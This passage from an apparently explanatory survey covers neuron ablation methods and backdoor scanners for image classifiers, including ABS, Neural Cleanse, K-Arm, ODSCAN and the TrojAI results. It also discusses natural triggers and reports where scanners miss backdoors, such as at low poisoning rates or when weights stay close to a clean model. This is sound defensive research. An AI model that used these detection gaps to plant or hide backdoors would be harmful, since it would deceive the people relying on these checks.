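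"Needed" can also mean either needed by the network as it stands or still needed after more training. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tested the stronger meaning by dividing each network into ten groups by weight size, removing one group at a time and retraining. Two residual networks for CIFAR-10 recovered from the loss of any group except the one with the largest weights. Without that group, they stayed at chance accuracy, about 10%.

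### What to put in the neuron's place

Replacing a neuron's activation with zero, its average or its value on another input can give different results. Take neuron a in the two-label network again, where its recorded activation is 20 and b is 5. Suppose a averages 15 over many pictures and is 70 on a picture of a car.

| Replacement for a | Airplane logit | Car logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 20) | 3 | 0 | airplane |
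| Zero | 1 | 0 | airplane |
| Average (15) | 2.5 | 0 | airplane |
| Value from the car picture (70) | 2 | 9 | car |

Setting neuron a to zero makes it seem to contribute 2 points to "airplane". Setting it to its average makes it seem to contribute only half a point, because the comparison is then with a typical picture. Replacing its value with the one from the car picture changes the label, which shows that a carries an important difference between the two pictures. It doesn't show that a was necessary for the label "airplane", since the replacement added evidence for "car" as well as removing evidence for "airplane".

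*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls these two effects *deletion* and *spoofing*. Deletion removes the information the neuron carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network in a state that no training input produced. In that state, later neurons may behave erratically, and the experimenter may mistake the disruption for proof that the neuron was important.

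To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that changes the model's outputs least on average. Every constant deletes the same information, because it is the same for every input, so any extra damage from using zero instead of the best constant must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model must choose the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as its average value, and 17.7% as much as a value copied from a random input. Spoofing therefore caused most of the damage that the usual methods measured, at least for these components, which are much larger than single neurons.

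Setting a neuron to its average activation can do significantly more damage than setting it to zero, as Morcos and colleagues found in their CIFAR-10 networks. A possible reason is that zero is a common activation in a ReLU network, while the average may be a value that never occurs. For example, a neuron that is 0 on nine pictures out of ten and 50 on the tenth has an average of 5, a value it never takes.

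A value copied from another input at least occurs naturally, and a well-chosen input can isolate one feature. For example, to test whether a neuron carries information about antlers, an experimenter could copy its value from the same photograph with the antlers painted out. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend this kind of comparison, partly because it tends to keep the network closer to its normal states. But the combination of old and new activations may still be unnatural, as in Grant and colleagues' disc example. Suitable pairs can also be hard to make, and a value from a closely matched photograph may still carry information that the ablation should have removed.

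Different replacement values sometimes give similar results. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages instead of zeros, the damage from removing groups of neurons correlated with the original results at 0.80 to 0.98. But *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case where zeros and values from other inputs "disagree completely about the same neurons". An ablation result that appears with only one replacement value is weak evidence that a label depends on the neuron.

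### Neurons that take over

Both neurons in the OR network are on from the start, but a backup neuron is harder to notice because it stays off until something disables the main one. Suppose neuron a is 1, a neuron d in the next layer computes relu(0.7 − 0.7a), and the output is a + d. Normally d is 0 and the output is 1. Setting a to 0 raises d to 0.7, so the output falls only to 0.7. Neuron a was producing the whole output, but ablation makes it look responsible for less than a third. Holding the rest of a's layer fixed doesn't prevent this, because d is in a later layer.

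Researchers have found such backups in language models, mostly among attention heads, the components that move information between words. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. They note that the remaining 30% is usually large enough to detect.

Redundancy varies a lot between groups of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that handle "an" followed by a vowel. The experiment measured how far the model's word probabilities moved from their original values, where 0 means no change. Removing any one of the six left this distance between 0.06 and 0.07. In a group that copies earlier text, removing a single neuron raised the distance from 0.05 to 7.37.

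One way to look for backups is to repeat the search after switching off everything it has already found. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, did this in ten models that read both text and images, to find neurons that make a model refuse harmful requests. Each round had three steps:

1. Use a probe to narrow about a million neurons down to roughly 2,000 candidates.
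2. Replace one candidate at a time with its average on harmless requests, and measure how much the probability of a refusal falls. Keep the neuron if the fall is clearly larger than for 300 control neurons.
3. Fix all the confirmed neurons at those averages for good, then start again on the altered model.

In one model, three rounds found 76, then 22, then 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found between 38% and 78% of the final total. Some of the neurons found later may not be backups, because each round tests only a limited number of candidates and earlier rounds could have missed neurons that were active all along. Three rounds may also be too few. In another model they found 64, 29 and 30 neurons, so a fourth round might have found many more.

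### Sharing the credit

Repeated ablation can still miss an OR pair, because switching off either neuron alone has no effect, so the search never confirms either of them. Testing neurons in pairs would solve this, but a layer with 512 feature maps has 130,816 pairs, and some functions may involve three or more neurons.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, borrow a solution from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to divide a reward among players who earned it together. Switch off every neuron, then switch them back on one at a time in a random order. Each neuron gets credit for the change in performance at the moment it comes on, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If N is the set of n neurons and V(S) is the network's performance with only the neurons in S switched on, the value of neuron i is

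φᵢ = (1/n) × sum over all S without i of [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where |S| is the number of neurons in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size that don't include i. This is the only formula that divides the whole performance among the neurons and meets three conditions. A neuron that never makes a difference gets zero, interchangeable neurons get equal values, and values for two performance measures add up when the measures do.

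In the OR network, the neuron that comes on first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0. In the AND network, the neuron that comes on second gets the 1. In both networks, each neuron's credit averages ½ over the two orders. The Shapley value therefore credits neurons that ablation misses in the OR network and that stimulation misses in the AND network. But because it is the same for both networks, it cannot show whether a neuron is necessary or sufficient.

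Computing a neuron's Shapley value exactly would take far too long for a real network. Ghorbani and Zou estimate it by sampling random orders of switching neurons off. They skip the part of each order where too few neurons are on for the network to work, and focus on neurons that might be among the most important. In an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 feature maps, switching off the ten maps with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and switching off 20 reduced it to 8%. Switching off 20 random maps made no difference.

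V can be any measure of performance, including how well the network recognises one class. Ghorbani and Zou tried this for four classes, including "zebra" and "dumbbell". Removing the 40 maps with the highest values for a class made the network much worse at recognising it but left overall accuracy intact. Removing the 40 maps whose ablation one at a time did the most damage had a smaller effect, so interactions between neurons seem to matter.

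One of the most important maps for "zebra" responded to diagonal stripes, which are a real feature of zebras. For "dumbbell", one map responded to the shape of a dumbbell and another to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them. The network used both maps to recognise dumbbells, and the high Shapley values alone could not show that the correlation with arms was spurious.

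## How does a scan confirm a suspect neuron, and how often is it right?

The stimulation step selects ten suspect neurons per model. This step sets a neuron's value directly, but an attacker can only change the picture, so ABS must then test whether any change to a picture has the same effect.

### When other neurons move too

Changing the picture to raise a suspect neuron's activation usually changes the activations of neighbouring neurons too, and those changes may cancel the suspect neuron's effect. Liu and colleagues call this *confounding*, and it is the main obstacle to confirming a suspect neuron.

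The two-label network used earlier can show how. It outputs "car" whenever neuron a exceeds 50 + b/2, so with b held at 5 the label changes at 52.5. Now suppose that a and b respond to the same parts of the picture, and that every change that raises a by 1 also raises b by 2. Starting from a = 20 and b = 5, b is then 2a − 35, and the value that a must exceed is

50 + (2a − 35)/2 = a + 32.5

This threshold rises as fast as a does, so no such change can turn "airplane" into "car". If b rises by only half a unit for each unit of a, the label changes when a reaches about 63 instead of 52.5.

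| How a reaches 70 | b | Airplane logit | Car logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation, with b held still | 5 | 2 | 9 | car |
| A picture that raises b twice as fast as a | 105 | 22 | 9 | airplane |
| A picture that raises b half as fast as a | 30 | 7 | 9 | car |

In Liu and colleagues' real example, the digit-reading model described earlier, none of the team's pictures raised the ordinary neuron's activation far enough to have any effect. This is not conclusive, because a picture designed to excite that neuron might have raised it further, so ABS tries to design one.

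Liu and colleagues expect compromised neurons to be less confounded than ordinary ones, because a universal trigger has to work whatever else is in the image. This is a generalisation about trained networks, and a very distinctive natural feature could be an exception.

### Designing a picture that excites the neuron

For a patch trigger, ABS builds an altered picture x′ from the original picture x, a trigger and a mask:

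x′ = x × (1 − mask) + trigger × mask

The multiplication works pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the trigger's pixel replaces it. The search usually starts with a random mask and a trigger identical to the picture. It then adjusts both in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces this cost:

cost = w₁ × f₂ − w₂ × f₁ + w₃ × sum(mask) − w₄ × SSIM(x, x′)

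The four w's are fixed weights that set how much each term counts.

- f₁ is the suspect neuron's activation on x′. It has a minus sign, so raising the neuron lowers the cost.
- f₂ is the change in the rest of the layer between x and x′. Penalising it favours pictures that do what stimulation did, which was to move one neuron and hold the others still.
- sum(mask) is the size of the patch. Without this term, the search could repaint the whole picture. If the mask grows past a set limit, ABS adds a much larger penalty in proportion to its size.
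- SSIM is a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, on a scale from −1 to 1. It matters mainly for filters, which have no mask to restrain them.

ABS tries only to excite the neuron, then checks whether the label has changed. Because the search objective has no term for any label, a changed label is fairly good evidence that the neuron drives the new label.

Liu and colleagues varied the weights to test how much the result depends on them. The average score of a group of backdoored models stayed at 98% when they changed w₂ or w₃ over a ten-thousandfold range. The score was more sensitive to the similarity weight w₄. It fell to 25% when w₄ was ten times its usual value, presumably because such a heavy weight leaves the picture almost unchanged.

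A mask and a fixed pattern cannot describe an Instagram filter, so for filters ABS computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the original pixel and the largest, smallest and average values in a small window around it. The search adjusts the weights. For example, doubling each pixel and subtracting the local average raises the contrast: where the average is 0.5, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.7 and a pixel of 0.4 becomes 0.3. One layer of such sums was enough for the two filters in the experiments. Liu and colleagues leave more complicated transformations to later work.

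### From a reconstructed trigger to a verdict

ABS uses 30% of the available pictures to reconstruct the trigger, then stamps that trigger on the rest. The attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger (REASR) is the share of the stamped pictures that the classifier assigns to the target label. With one picture for each of ten labels, about seven are left for testing, so a single picture can change the REASR by about 14 percentage points.

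To decide whether a suspect neuron's REASR is suspiciously high, ABS also computes the REASR for 100 randomly chosen neurons of the same model. It reports a backdoor if the suspect's score is an outlier among them. Comparing neurons within the same model accounts for some models being easier to fool than others. The test cannot rule out a natural feature, because a neuron for an unusually strong natural feature would also be an outlier.

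### The 2019 evaluation

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, which covered six datasets and seven architectures. They made 170 of the backdoored models using five patches, two patterns that slightly alter the pixels, and two Instagram filters. The other seven came from earlier papers on backdoors. They gave ABS one clean picture per label.

| Task | Architecture | REASR of backdoored models | Highest REASR of a clean model |
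|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | NiN | 90–100% | 80% |
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | VGG | 90–100% | 80% |
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | two ResNets | 90–100% | 60% |
| German traffic signs | NiN, VGG, ResNet | 93–100% | 33–65% |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG | 90–100% | 20% |
| Faces | VGG | 100% | 10% |
| Age from a photograph | small network | 100% | 38% |
| Finding US traffic signs in street scenes | Fast R-CNN | 77–98% | 5% |

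The team had 20 clean models for each combination of dataset and architecture in the first four rows, but only one for each in the last four, so the low clean scores in those last four rows don't show much. On CIFAR-10 the gap narrows to ten points. Only two of the 20 clean VGG models reached 80%, and most scored below 65%. The antler-like patterns mentioned earlier came from high-scoring clean models.

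No single threshold would work for all these models. The lowest score for a backdoored model, 77%, came from a sign detector whose trigger was an image of a bomb, and any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag the highest-scoring clean CIFAR-10 models. Comparing each model with clean models of the same kind would solve this, but someone who downloads a model seldom has any. The outlier test is designed for that situation, but Liu and colleagues report the raw REASR instead of the test's verdicts, arguing that the verdicts depend on adjustable settings. Their evaluation therefore shows that backdoored and clean models score differently, but not how often the complete scanner would be wrong.

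Measurements from the scan are consistent with confounding. In the CIFAR-10 NiN models, reconstruction raised the activation of rejected suspects by at most 7.6 times its original value, but raised that of confirmed neurons by 102 times. The highest logit rose from about 9 to 18 for rejected suspects and from 10 to 113 for confirmed neurons. The contrast was much weaker for the age classifier, with a rise from 0 to 1.9 for rejected suspects and from 2.1 to 3.8 for confirmed neurons. Some difference was to be expected because the team had sorted the neurons into these groups by REASR.

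The backdoored models averaged between two and eight confirmed neurons each, and a trigger reconstructed from any one of them worked. In 15 NiN models, the team also reconstructed triggers from all the confirmed neurons together, but these looked no better than triggers from one neuron.

The mask limit mattered a great deal. The team planted triggers of different sizes in CIFAR-10 models and scanned the models with different limits.

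| Size of the planted trigger (share of the picture) | REASR, limit 2% | REASR, limit 6% | REASR, limit 14% | REASR, limit 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 14% | 13% | 33% | 85% | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 40% | 75% | 100% |

Whenever the limit was at least as large as the trigger, the REASR was 85% or more. When the limit was smaller, ABS often failed. All the other experiments used a limit of 6%, which favored ABS because most of the planted triggers also covered about 6% of the picture. Someone scanning an unknown model doesn't know the trigger's size. A larger limit seems less likely to miss the trigger, but it would probably also raise the scores of clean models, because a larger patch has more room for a natural feature. The team gives scores at other limits only for backdoored models.

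Two smaller experiments relaxed the usual conditions. In the first, ABS had no clean pictures and used artificial ones that the team had generated from the model. It still reached a REASR of at least 80% on 20 of 23 backdoored NiN models. In the second, the team planted ten triggers in a CIFAR-10 model, each of which diverted only one class. With five extra pictures per label, ABS found nine of the triggers and missed the one that made the model classify horses as ships. False positives became more likely because a reconstructed pattern had to divert only one class, and the REASR for "deer" was 100% in clean models.

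### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

ABS's main rival in 2019 was Neural Cleanse, which ignores hidden neurons. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to all the available pictures. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, Neural Cleanse treats the pattern as a trigger. It measures "much smaller" with an anomaly index:

index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

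MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Suppose five labels need patterns of 20, 90, 100, 110 and 120 pixels. The median is 100, the distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and their median is 10. The index for the 20-pixel pattern is 80/(1.4826 × 10), or about 5.4, well above the usual threshold of 2.

Neural Cleanse searches directly for a pattern that produces the label, so it can find a natural feature instead of the planted trigger. On the model with the yellow rectangle, it produced something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and something like an airplane's wing 40% of the time, depending on the random starting point. ABS uses its suspect neurons to narrow the search.

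Liu and colleagues report a 98% detection rate for ABS on CIFAR-10 NiN models with pixel triggers, using one image per label. Neural Cleanse detected 22% with the same amount of data and 67% with the full training set of 50,000 images. For filter triggers, ABS again detected 98%, while Neural Cleanse detected 17% with either amount of data.

These percentages measure different things. A rate of 67% for Neural Cleanse means that it flagged the right target label in 67% of the backdoored models, averaged over five runs. The 98% for ABS is an average of REASR values across seven kinds of pixel trigger, six of which scored 100% and one 90%. ABS either flags or misses a model with a REASR of 90%, so the average could be higher or lower than the share of correct verdicts. The average also doesn't measure performance on clean models.

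The trigger's size favoured ABS too. In another experiment, Neural Cleanse detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the picture and none that covered more than 6%. The main comparison used triggers of about 6%, near the size at which Neural Cleanse stops detecting them. The team tried to improve its results by adjusting its settings. One change raised its detection rate on VGG models from 27% to 60%, but the share of clean models it correctly passed fell from 100% to 72%. ABS probably had a real advantage when pictures were scarce or triggers were large, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

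ABS was also faster in every completed comparison, particularly when there were many labels. Neural Cleanse repeats its search for every label, whereas ABS reconstructs triggers for ten neurons regardless of the number of labels.

| Model | Labels | ABS | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 10 | 2 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 10 | 21 minutes | 23 minutes |
| German traffic signs, ResNet110 | 43 | 26 minutes | 14 hours |
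| ImageNet, VGG | 1,000 | 82 minutes | did not finish |
| Faces, VGG | 2,622 | 5 hours | did not finish in 96 hours |

On the face model, ABS spent nearly all its time on stimulation and five minutes on reconstruction, but on the CIFAR-10 ResNet110 models, reconstruction took most of the time.

### Thirty models of unknown history

Liu and colleagues also downloaded 30 models from a public collection, 15 that estimate a person's age group and 15 that classify a person as male or female. Without knowing whether any contained a backdoor, they scanned each model with one picture per label, then tested the reconstructed triggers on 1,000 other pictures.

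One age model stood out because its reconstructed trigger made it assign 88% of the test pictures to the 25–32 age group, while the next-highest REASR among the age models was 57%. The model was also slightly less accurate than the others, at 71.2% compared with an average of 75.3%. Among the gender models, the highest REASR was 86%, but others reached 83% and 80%, so it was hardly an outlier. A high REASR may be normal for a classifier with only two labels, because a pattern has to push pictures across only one decision boundary.

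The team described the age model as "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". The scan had found a pattern that worked on most pictures, but it could not tell whether an attacker was responsible, because a badly chosen set of training photographs could have produced the same score.

### What other teams found

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) reported the most damaging retest of ABS in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. They ran the published ABS code, which reports a backdoor when the REASR exceeds 88%, on the kind of attack ABS is designed to find. Their triggers were small white shapes that covered 3.5% of the picture and worked on every class. They trained two architectures on CIFAR-10 and two on German traffic signs, poisoning 50%, 11%, 1.5% or none of the training data.

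At poisoning rates of 11% and 1.5%, the attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time, but ABS missed all of them. A lower threshold would not have helped much, because the backdoored models scored close to the clean ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it over many. That would undermine the assumption that stimulating one neuron is enough.

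They got a similar result at 50% poisoning when they added the backdoor to a clean model while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value. On CIFAR-10, the highest REASR was 22% for the backdoored ResNet and 21% for the clean one. For VGG, it was 56% for the backdoored model and 58% for the clean one.

This is hard to reconcile with the original evaluation, which included models with 1% and 9% poisoning and reported scores near 100%. Qiu and colleagues point out that each published score covers three models with different poisoning rates, with no explanation of how the three were combined, and that only the best case matches their own results. They tested only four models at each rate, and the architectures differed slightly from those used in 2019. Still, attackers generally poison only a few percent of the data, so a scanner that needed much more would miss most realistic attacks.

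Neural Cleanse also did badly in this retest. With two labels, its anomaly index is useless because both trigger sizes are equally far from their median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67. With more labels, Qiu and colleagues tested it on eight pairs of clean and backdoored models, covering four large architectures. It told the two models apart in only one pair, a VGG network on CIFAR-10, and either flagged both or passed both in the other seven. They still judged it the most robust of the three scanners they examined.

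*MM-BD* (2022) compares ABS with several other scanners on a wider range of triggers. ABS did well on patches and on patterns blended into the picture, but poorly on additive triggers, such as a faint chessboard or a change to a single pixel, even though the researchers chose the threshold that suited ABS best. In the 2019 tests, ABS scored 90% or more on both perturbation triggers, but the ABS team had planted them by poisoning half the training data. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that ABS works best when that much of the data is poisoned.

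*MM-BD* proposes a scanner that needs no clean pictures and no assumption about the kind of trigger. For each label, it searches all possible inputs for the one that puts the label's logit furthest above the highest other logit. An unusually large lead for one label suggests a backdoor. The reasoning is that an attacker's trigger looks much the same in every poisoned picture, while ordinary subjects such as birds vary a lot, so the model learns to respond to the trigger with excessive confidence. The scanner measures at the output the same strong response that ABS looks for in a single neuron, so it doesn't matter how many neurons produce it.

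### Making the scan faster

Eiermann's method, which stimulates one neuron from each group of similar ones, improved detection more than speed. At best, it raised the REASR by 33% and the number of compromised neurons found by 59%. Perhaps near-duplicate neurons had taken up several of the ten places on ABS's list.

*AGNES* (Dhonthi Ramesh Babu, Eiermann and colleagues, 2024) describes another scanner, guided by network abstraction, and reports that it outperformed many existing methods in several case studies. The paper also counts unintended links that a model picks up from its data as backdoors, such as labelling any sign with a rural background "animal crossing". Finding such a link is therefore a success rather than a false positive, though the user still has to find out where it came from.

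K-Arm, a later scanner from the Purdue group behind ABS, saved more time by dividing the search for a trigger differently. Reese and colleagues describe how it works on one label at a time and keeps switching between labels. It favours labels whose patterns are already small or are shrinking quickly, but chooses partly at random so that it also searches labels whose patterns shrink slowly at first. In one TrojAI model, the true target label needed a larger pattern than many other labels until the fifth round of the search, when it finally stood out. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse, and was slightly more accurate.

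Speed is essential when scanning object detectors. These models find and label several objects in one picture, so a scanner has to consider which object the trigger affects, where the trigger goes and what the new label is. In TrojAI's tenth round, scanners had ten minutes per model, but existing ones such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours on average, 300 times the limit.

The Purdue group developed ODSCAN, which first chooses a few likely pairs of victim and target classes. It then optimises a trigger against all the model's candidate boxes for a few steps, keeps the boxes where the target label's score is rising most, and repeats. Unlike ABS, it does not look for a compromised neuron first. A scan took a few hundred seconds. On 594 models from two TrojAI rounds, ODSCAN averaged 0.94 accuracy, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification.

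### TrojAI's verdict on the two main approaches

By the end of TrojAI, the competing teams had settled on two main ways of detecting backdoors. *Trigger inversion* methods, such as ABS, Neural Cleanse, K-Arm and ODSCAN, reconstruct a trigger from the model. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it on any input. For example, one team added up the weights leading from the last hidden layer to each label. A universal trigger has to make the model give all kinds of pictures the target label, which tends to leave that label with an unusually large total. Other teams trained a classifier on the weights of many models known to be clean or backdoored.

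Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew larger. Weight analysis was much faster and worked best on smaller models when a team had similar models to learn from. In large, complex models, traces of a backdoor became too faint for this method to detect.

Results from three rounds show why neither approach won everywhere. Each score below is an AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

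| TrojAI round | Weight analysis with a linear classifier | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

The first object-detection round used only two architectures and one dataset, so a classifier could learn what clean and backdoored weights looked like. The 2023 round mixed datasets and architectures, and the same approach of classifying weights did little better than guessing. Trigger inversion depends less on examples of similar models because it tests each model's behaviour directly.

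The evidence only weakly supports testing single neurons. Reese and colleagues divide trigger inversion into methods that work from the input, from suspect neurons, or from patterns across a whole layer. They say the neuron-based methods are more precise but need a lot of computation in models with many neurons. Several later successful scanners, including ODSCAN and the winning scanner for large language models, relied on the model's outputs instead.

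All these methods also assume that the trigger is small and consistent, and they struggle when it resembles ordinary data. Their great advantage over weight analysis, which gives only a probability, is that they produce a trigger an investigator can look at and test on new pictures. The final report therefore suggests using weight analysis to screen models quickly and trigger inversion to check the ones it flags.

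A quick screen can misclassify models if the clean models used to set its threshold are too similar to each other. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a weight-based test for language models that flagged every backdoor in its experiments. It also flagged two clean models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, that scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. The original estimate of false positives had used only clean models from one training recipe. TrojAI's testers found the same weakness in many of the programme's detectors, which worked well on a new architecture or dataset but were extremely sensitive to changes in the learning rate or the length of training.

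## Why do classifiers that nobody tampered with look backdoored?

The antler-like patterns mentioned earlier came from clean CIFAR-10 models that Liu and colleagues scanned with ABS. Stamping such a pattern on pictures of other things made the models classify up to 80% of them as deer.

The clean models' score of 100% for "deer" in the test of one-class triggers is based on very few pictures. ABS had about six per class, and all the clean scores in that test are multiples of a sixth, so the 100% probably means six pictures out of six. Other classes had much lower scores, with 50% for "dog" and 0% for "horse" and "ship". Neural Cleanse also found antlers in a model whose planted trigger led to "airplane", so a backdoored model can have natural triggers too.

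While working on EX-RAY, Liu and colleagues found a more striking case in a clean, publicly available ImageNet model. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels, about 1% of the picture, resembled the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird. With the patch in the top-left corner, the model classified 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos.

Another clean model, from TrojAI's second round, had to tell apart two made-up traffic signs, both blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS reconstructed a patch that resembled one of the symbols, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored. The patch was about as small as a planted trigger, so its size did not indicate that it was natural.

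### Where natural triggers come from

The octagons differ so little that pasting one sign's symbol on another removes most of the difference between the two classes. The symbol determines the correct label, so the model isn't relying on a spurious correlation. If the patch covers the old symbol, a person might agree with the model's new label.

Antlers and beaks are also real features of the animals they indicate, but deer and trucks differ in many other ways. The model errs by giving one feature so much weight that it overrides the rest of the picture.

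The clearest source of spurious correlations is accidents in the training data. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, describe a clean model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Adding the word "tomatoes" flipped its classification of 90% of the test reviews. The word is irrelevant to whether a reviewer liked a film, so the model had probably picked up a quirk of its training text. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) attributes natural backdoors in models that read computer code to the same kind of accident.

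Some triggers show no recognisable feature. The search for a trigger adjusts pixels until the label changes, and nearly any network has some patterns of this kind that will change it. In one clean TrojAI model, the two classes had such similar symbols that Liu and colleagues think small, arbitrary changes were enough to confuse them. The patch that ABS found there looked like neither sign. This probably isn't a spurious correlation, since no identifiable feature of the data correlates with the label, but a pattern that looks like noise to a person might reflect a faint regularity in the training pictures.

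### Why a larger size limit makes matters worse

A scanner needs a limit on the size of the triggers it considers. Raising that limit from 900 to 3,200 pixels keeps every natural trigger that was already possible and allows new ones, because a larger patch has room for a whole beak or a whole bird. In the extreme case, covering 80% of a picture with a picture of another class will nearly always, and correctly, change the label.

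A low limit can miss backdoors, because attackers can use large triggers. The polygon triggers planted in the round 2 models ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. Some other attacks use the reflection of a whole picture, or a combination of two ordinary objects. Liu and colleagues had to raise ABS's limit to look for these attacks, and ABS then flagged nearly every clean model.

| Clean models | Largest trigger allowed | Models flagged by ABS |
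|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2 | 900 pixels | 218 of 552 |
| TrojAI round 2 | 3,200 pixels | more than 400 of 552 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 pixels (25% of the picture) | 17 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 600 pixels (59% of the picture) | 20 of 20 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 pixels (8% of the picture) | 16 of 17 |

The 900-pixel limit in round 2 was a compromise that still missed 22 of the 276 models with polygon triggers and flagged about 40% of the clean ones.

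Searching for triggers that divert only one class adds false positives, because there are many pairs of classes to try. A model with 25 classes, the most in round 2, has 25 × 24 = 600 pairs of victim and target. If each pair had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of having a natural trigger, about 45% of such models would have at least one.

Having few clean pictures also makes the problem worse. In round 4, the testers supplied only 2 to 5 clean pictures, down from 10 to 20 in earlier rounds. ABS flagged 355 of 504 clean models in that round, up from 208 of 504 in round 3, even though its size limit was lower. A search can easily find a pattern that works on three pictures but fails on the next hundred, so a model can look backdoored without having a usable trigger.

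### Looking for natural versions of known attacks

Tao and colleagues measured how common natural triggers are. They took 20 kinds of planted backdoor, 11 for images and 9 for text, and looked for a natural counterpart of each in 56 downloaded models that other people had trained normally. These were 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse software.

For images, they wrote each kind of trigger as a transformation with adjustable settings, then searched for the settings that minimised

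cost = error in producing the target label + λ × k × (d/β)^b

Here d measures how much the trigger changes the picture, and β is the largest change allowed. The constants λ and k set the weight of the penalty, and b is greater than 1, so the penalty rises steeply as d approaches and passes β. For a patch, d is the number of changed pixels. For a faint overlay, it is the largest change to any pixel, and for a filter it is the change in features computed by a separate network. Unlike ABS, the search doesn't start from a suspect neuron.

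For most attacks, the search used 100 pictures for a CIFAR-10 model and 300 for an ImageNet model. Tao and colleagues then tested each trigger on the whole test set, or on all the test pictures of the victim class. They counted a trigger only if it changed the picture no more than the planted version did. The table gives average success rates for 20 CIFAR-10 models.

| Attack | What it does to the picture | Trigger for every class | Trigger for one class |
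|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | adds a fixed patch | 88% | 95% |
| Dynamic | adds a patch that varies with the picture | 84% | 89% |
| Input-aware | changes a set of pixels that varies with the picture | 58% | 47% |
| Composite | mixes in half of another picture | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet | warps the picture slightly | 32% | 45% |
| Invisible | adds a faint hidden code | 96% | 91% |
| Blend | overlays a faint pattern | 86% | 95% |
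| Reflection | overlays a reflection | 80% | 84% |
| SIG | adds faint stripes | 69% | 73% |
| Filter | applies a photo filter | 68% | 68% |
| DFST | gives the picture a sunrise style | 90% | 97% |

The team judged WaNet to be the only image attack with no natural counterpart, because it twists lines in a very specific way. Such twists don't occur in real photographs, so a model wouldn't learn them from normal training. The team found 315 natural backdoors across the 56 models, with at least one in each. Existing scanners found far fewer, all of them patches. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and a third scanner found 65.

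Some of these results are weak evidence that the models are faulty. If half of a picture shows an airplane, "airplane" is a reasonable answer, so the 100% for composite triggers is unsurprising. In principle, the team required that a trigger not change how a person judges the picture, but the search used the limit β in place of that judgement. The table may also overstate typical success rates, because the team tried several target labels per model and, for triggers that work on every class, reported the highest rates.

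The small patches are harder to dismiss. In one ImageNet model, a natural patch that covered 0.9% of the picture produced the target label on 94% of the 50,000 validation pictures. The planted trigger the team compared it with covered 4.6%. Neural Cleanse relies on planted triggers being unusually small, but here the natural one was about a fifth the size of the planted one.

*Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports similar results for clean models that read digits, traffic signs and faces. In each model, the reconstructed triggers favoured one class, with success rates of 81%, 74% and 90%. We would expect this if some classes have much stronger features than others, as deer do in CIFAR-10.

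### How much comes from the data

To find out what causes natural triggers, Tao and colleagues built some that worked on three CIFAR-10 models with different architectures, then tried them on other models trained on the same data. Most still succeeded more than 70% of the time, although chance is 10%. Changing the training settings made less difference. Training on smaller batches of pictures lowered the success rates by about 20 points, but the triggers still worked at least about half the time.

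The team concludes that the dataset is the main cause, and suspects that the models learn the same low-level spurious features from it. The conclusion about the dataset is well supported, but the explanation by spurious features is less certain, because antlers, which are not a spurious feature, would also transfer from model to model.

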